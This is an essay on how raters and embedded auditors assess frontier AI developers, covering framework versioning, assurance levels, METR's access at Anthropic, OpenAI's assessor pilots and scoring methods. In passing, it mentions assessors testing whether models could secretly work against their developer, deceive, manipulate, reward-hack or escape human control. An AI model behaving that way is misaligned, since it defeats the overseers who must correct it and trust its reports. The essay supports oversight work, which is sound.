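Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic a score of 34% for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic released version 3.0, which dropped the general pledge to pause, after their assessment had closed. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI has since updated its ratings, but anyone who still relies on the 34% is judging Anthropic by a policy it has replaced.

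Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced with different text at the same web address or under the same version label. A rater that waits for a new version number would miss these changes.

The best remedy is a *redline*, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu found that Anthropic's redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 marked all five material changes. Anthropic's changelog and version history clearly identified only three. California requires large developers to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but not a list of what changed.

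### Early warnings and harm

Most of the seven measures are early warnings, because a company can do badly on them before anyone gets hurt. Incidents measure harm that happened or nearly happened. A rater should publish the two kinds of score separately, so that one doesn't influence the other and so that it's possible to check whether bad early-warning scores are followed by more harm the next year.

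An outsider can check dated public promises, test products on sale and compare versions of a safety framework. But it takes access to people and records inside the company to judge how secure the model weights are, how internal models are tested, who has real power to stop a release, and when the first sign of an incident appeared. Raters who rely on public information therefore have the least evidence about some of the most dangerous failures.

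### A proposal for auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information verify companies' safety claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its governance and internal use of models.

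The proposal defines four *AI Assurance Levels*, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. They don't describe how safe the company is.

| Level | What it provides | Status in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers particular systems | The best current practice, and a baseline for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
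| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and broader checks than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A rater could print the assurance level beside each grade, so that readers could tell a B based on a company's own documents from a B that an auditor had confirmed. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, because a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

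To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. It also recommends a separate body to oversee the auditors. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have all since begun assessing leading developers. These staff know the work well, but their employers stand to gain from more of it.

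### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to that of employees. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

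These terms are much better than the ones METR had before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier agreement that gave Anthropic the right to veto it. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the authors changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

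A reviewer with deeper access has already reached a more critical finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

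Readers can check little of the evidence behind METR's wider assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but it noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers would most want to see evidence of that kind. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, which covered only narrow categories.

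Critics also question METR's independence. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says personal ties matter just as much. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will.

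The last point is the strongest. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Anthropic can send METR away, which a bank can't do with its examiners. METR's main power is to tell the public if Anthropic restricts its work. That may be enough while Anthropic cares about its reputation for openness, but this power would be weakest in a crisis, when the company had the most to hide.

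### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly pledged employee-level access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with agreements covering four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects many of their terms, and two of the assessors have published their own accounts.

| Assessor | Task | An important limit |
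|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding good results | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
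| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

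Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's restrictions. The nonprofit's staff, each approved by OpenAI, will have six weeks of access from early December. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, so at least one body that oversees OpenAI will see the findings on internal models.

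Goodfire is the least like an independent auditor. Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned down the idea. Its research may still make OpenAI's models safer, but a rater shouldn't count that research as an outside check.

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, and MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than he promised. Unless Altman set a deadline, the pledge is so far unfulfilled but not broken. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a good test of follow-through.

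*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also give the company time to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. For other findings, it could let a company present a problem as solved on the day the public first hears of it. Assessors should therefore publish the date they reported each problem and the date the company fixed it.

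### The deadline of 31 December

More companies will soon have outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026. This sets a deadline for a pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Cotra argues that the science of keeping control of AI is too young for ordinary auditing, because companies don't make standardised safety claims and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She thinks companies need to publish their evidence so that researchers can work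 out what the standards should be.

This is a good reason not to treat an auditor's approval as proof of safety. But auditors can already answer simpler factual questions, such as whether a company tested a model before its staff started using it.

### Who lets the assessors in

Inside access could make a ranking less fair, because companies decide whether to grant it. The Accord's deadline applies to five of the nine companies in the July 2026 index (counting SpaceX as xAI's owner), but not to Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. An earlier pilot by METR had the same problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which later ranked as the top four in the July index.

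If a rater deducts points for every problem inspectors find and ignores what it can't see, companies will score best by keeping inspectors out. If the rater instead gives no credit for unverified practices, the ranking will mostly reward cooperation with inspectors.

When auditors can't verify every indicator, a range of possible scores is more accurate than a single score. Suppose auditors have verified every indicator at an open company and given it 60 out of 100. At a second company they could check only half of the indicators, and it averaged 70 on those. Its true score could be anywhere from 35, if it would get zero on the rest, to 85, if it would get full marks. Because that range extends below 60, a reader shouldn't conclude that the second company is safer.

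When evidence is secret, readers have to trust the assessor. A company could let two assessors study the same files separately and publish how often they agreed. This would show how reliable their judgments were without revealing trade secrets, although both could still make the same mistake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar concern from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

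Each new assessor is also another target for attackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and the other involved attackers probing its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A successful attack on METR could do much more damage as it gains access to more companies' secrets.

### One grade, a profile or probabilities

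An overall grade can hide a serious weakness in one domain. In July 2026 Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, with a D+ for Existential Safety. Each domain counts for only a sixth of the overall score, so an F in Existential Safety would still have left Anthropic with at least 2.38, enough to keep its C+ and first place.

Averaging grades also gives the gap between an F and a D the same weight as the gap between a B and an A, but the difference in danger may be much larger at the bottom. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly risk of a serious failure in an area is 27% for an F, 9% for a D, 3% for a C, 1% for a B and a third of a percent for an A. If failures are independent, a company with a C in all six areas has a 17% chance of at least one serious failure in a year. A company with three A's and three F's has the same average grade but a 61% chance.

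A *profile*, which shows a separate grade for each area, avoids this problem. The Future of Life Institute already publishes one, though its overall ranking is easier to quote. If companies were ranked by their lowest domain grade instead, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, Google DeepMind would follow at D, and the other six companies would get an F. This would separate fewer companies, but readers would be unlikely to mistake first place for safety when the top grade is a D+.

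Neither a grade nor a profile states what will happen. A rater could instead publish probabilities of named events. For example, it might give a company a 30% chance of releasing a major model in the first half of 2027 without a system card on the same day. Readers could check the forecast with the *Brier score*:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 30% forecast would score 0.49 if the company released a model without a card, and 0.09 if it didn't.

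The Brier score also rewards honesty. A rater that believes the probability is q but publishes p should expect an average score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

Suppose a rater gives each of the three leading companies a 20% chance of a late or missing system card next year, and each of the other six a 60% chance. One leader and four of the others then publish late or not at all. The rater's average Brier score is 0.231, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have received by saying 50% for everyone. One year of forecasts about nine companies would prove little, but a rater could forecast several kinds of event twice a year and build a record.

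Forecasts also have weaknesses. A company might publish a two-page system card just to prevent the named event. Publishing a forecast can also change a company's conduct, just as publishing a grade can. And a company can't learn what to fix from a probability, so a rater would still need the profile.

Probabilities would be especially useful when assessors can't publish their evidence. For example, METR could state how likely it thinks Anthropic is to miss a safety deadline, and readers could later compare that forecast with what happened. Over time, they could judge METR by its record, even if they never saw the redacted files.

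This works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly risk of one at 2% per company and another puts it at 0.2%. If nine companies go two years without a catastrophe, that record is only 1.4 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one, so readers would still have almost no way to tell which assessor was right.
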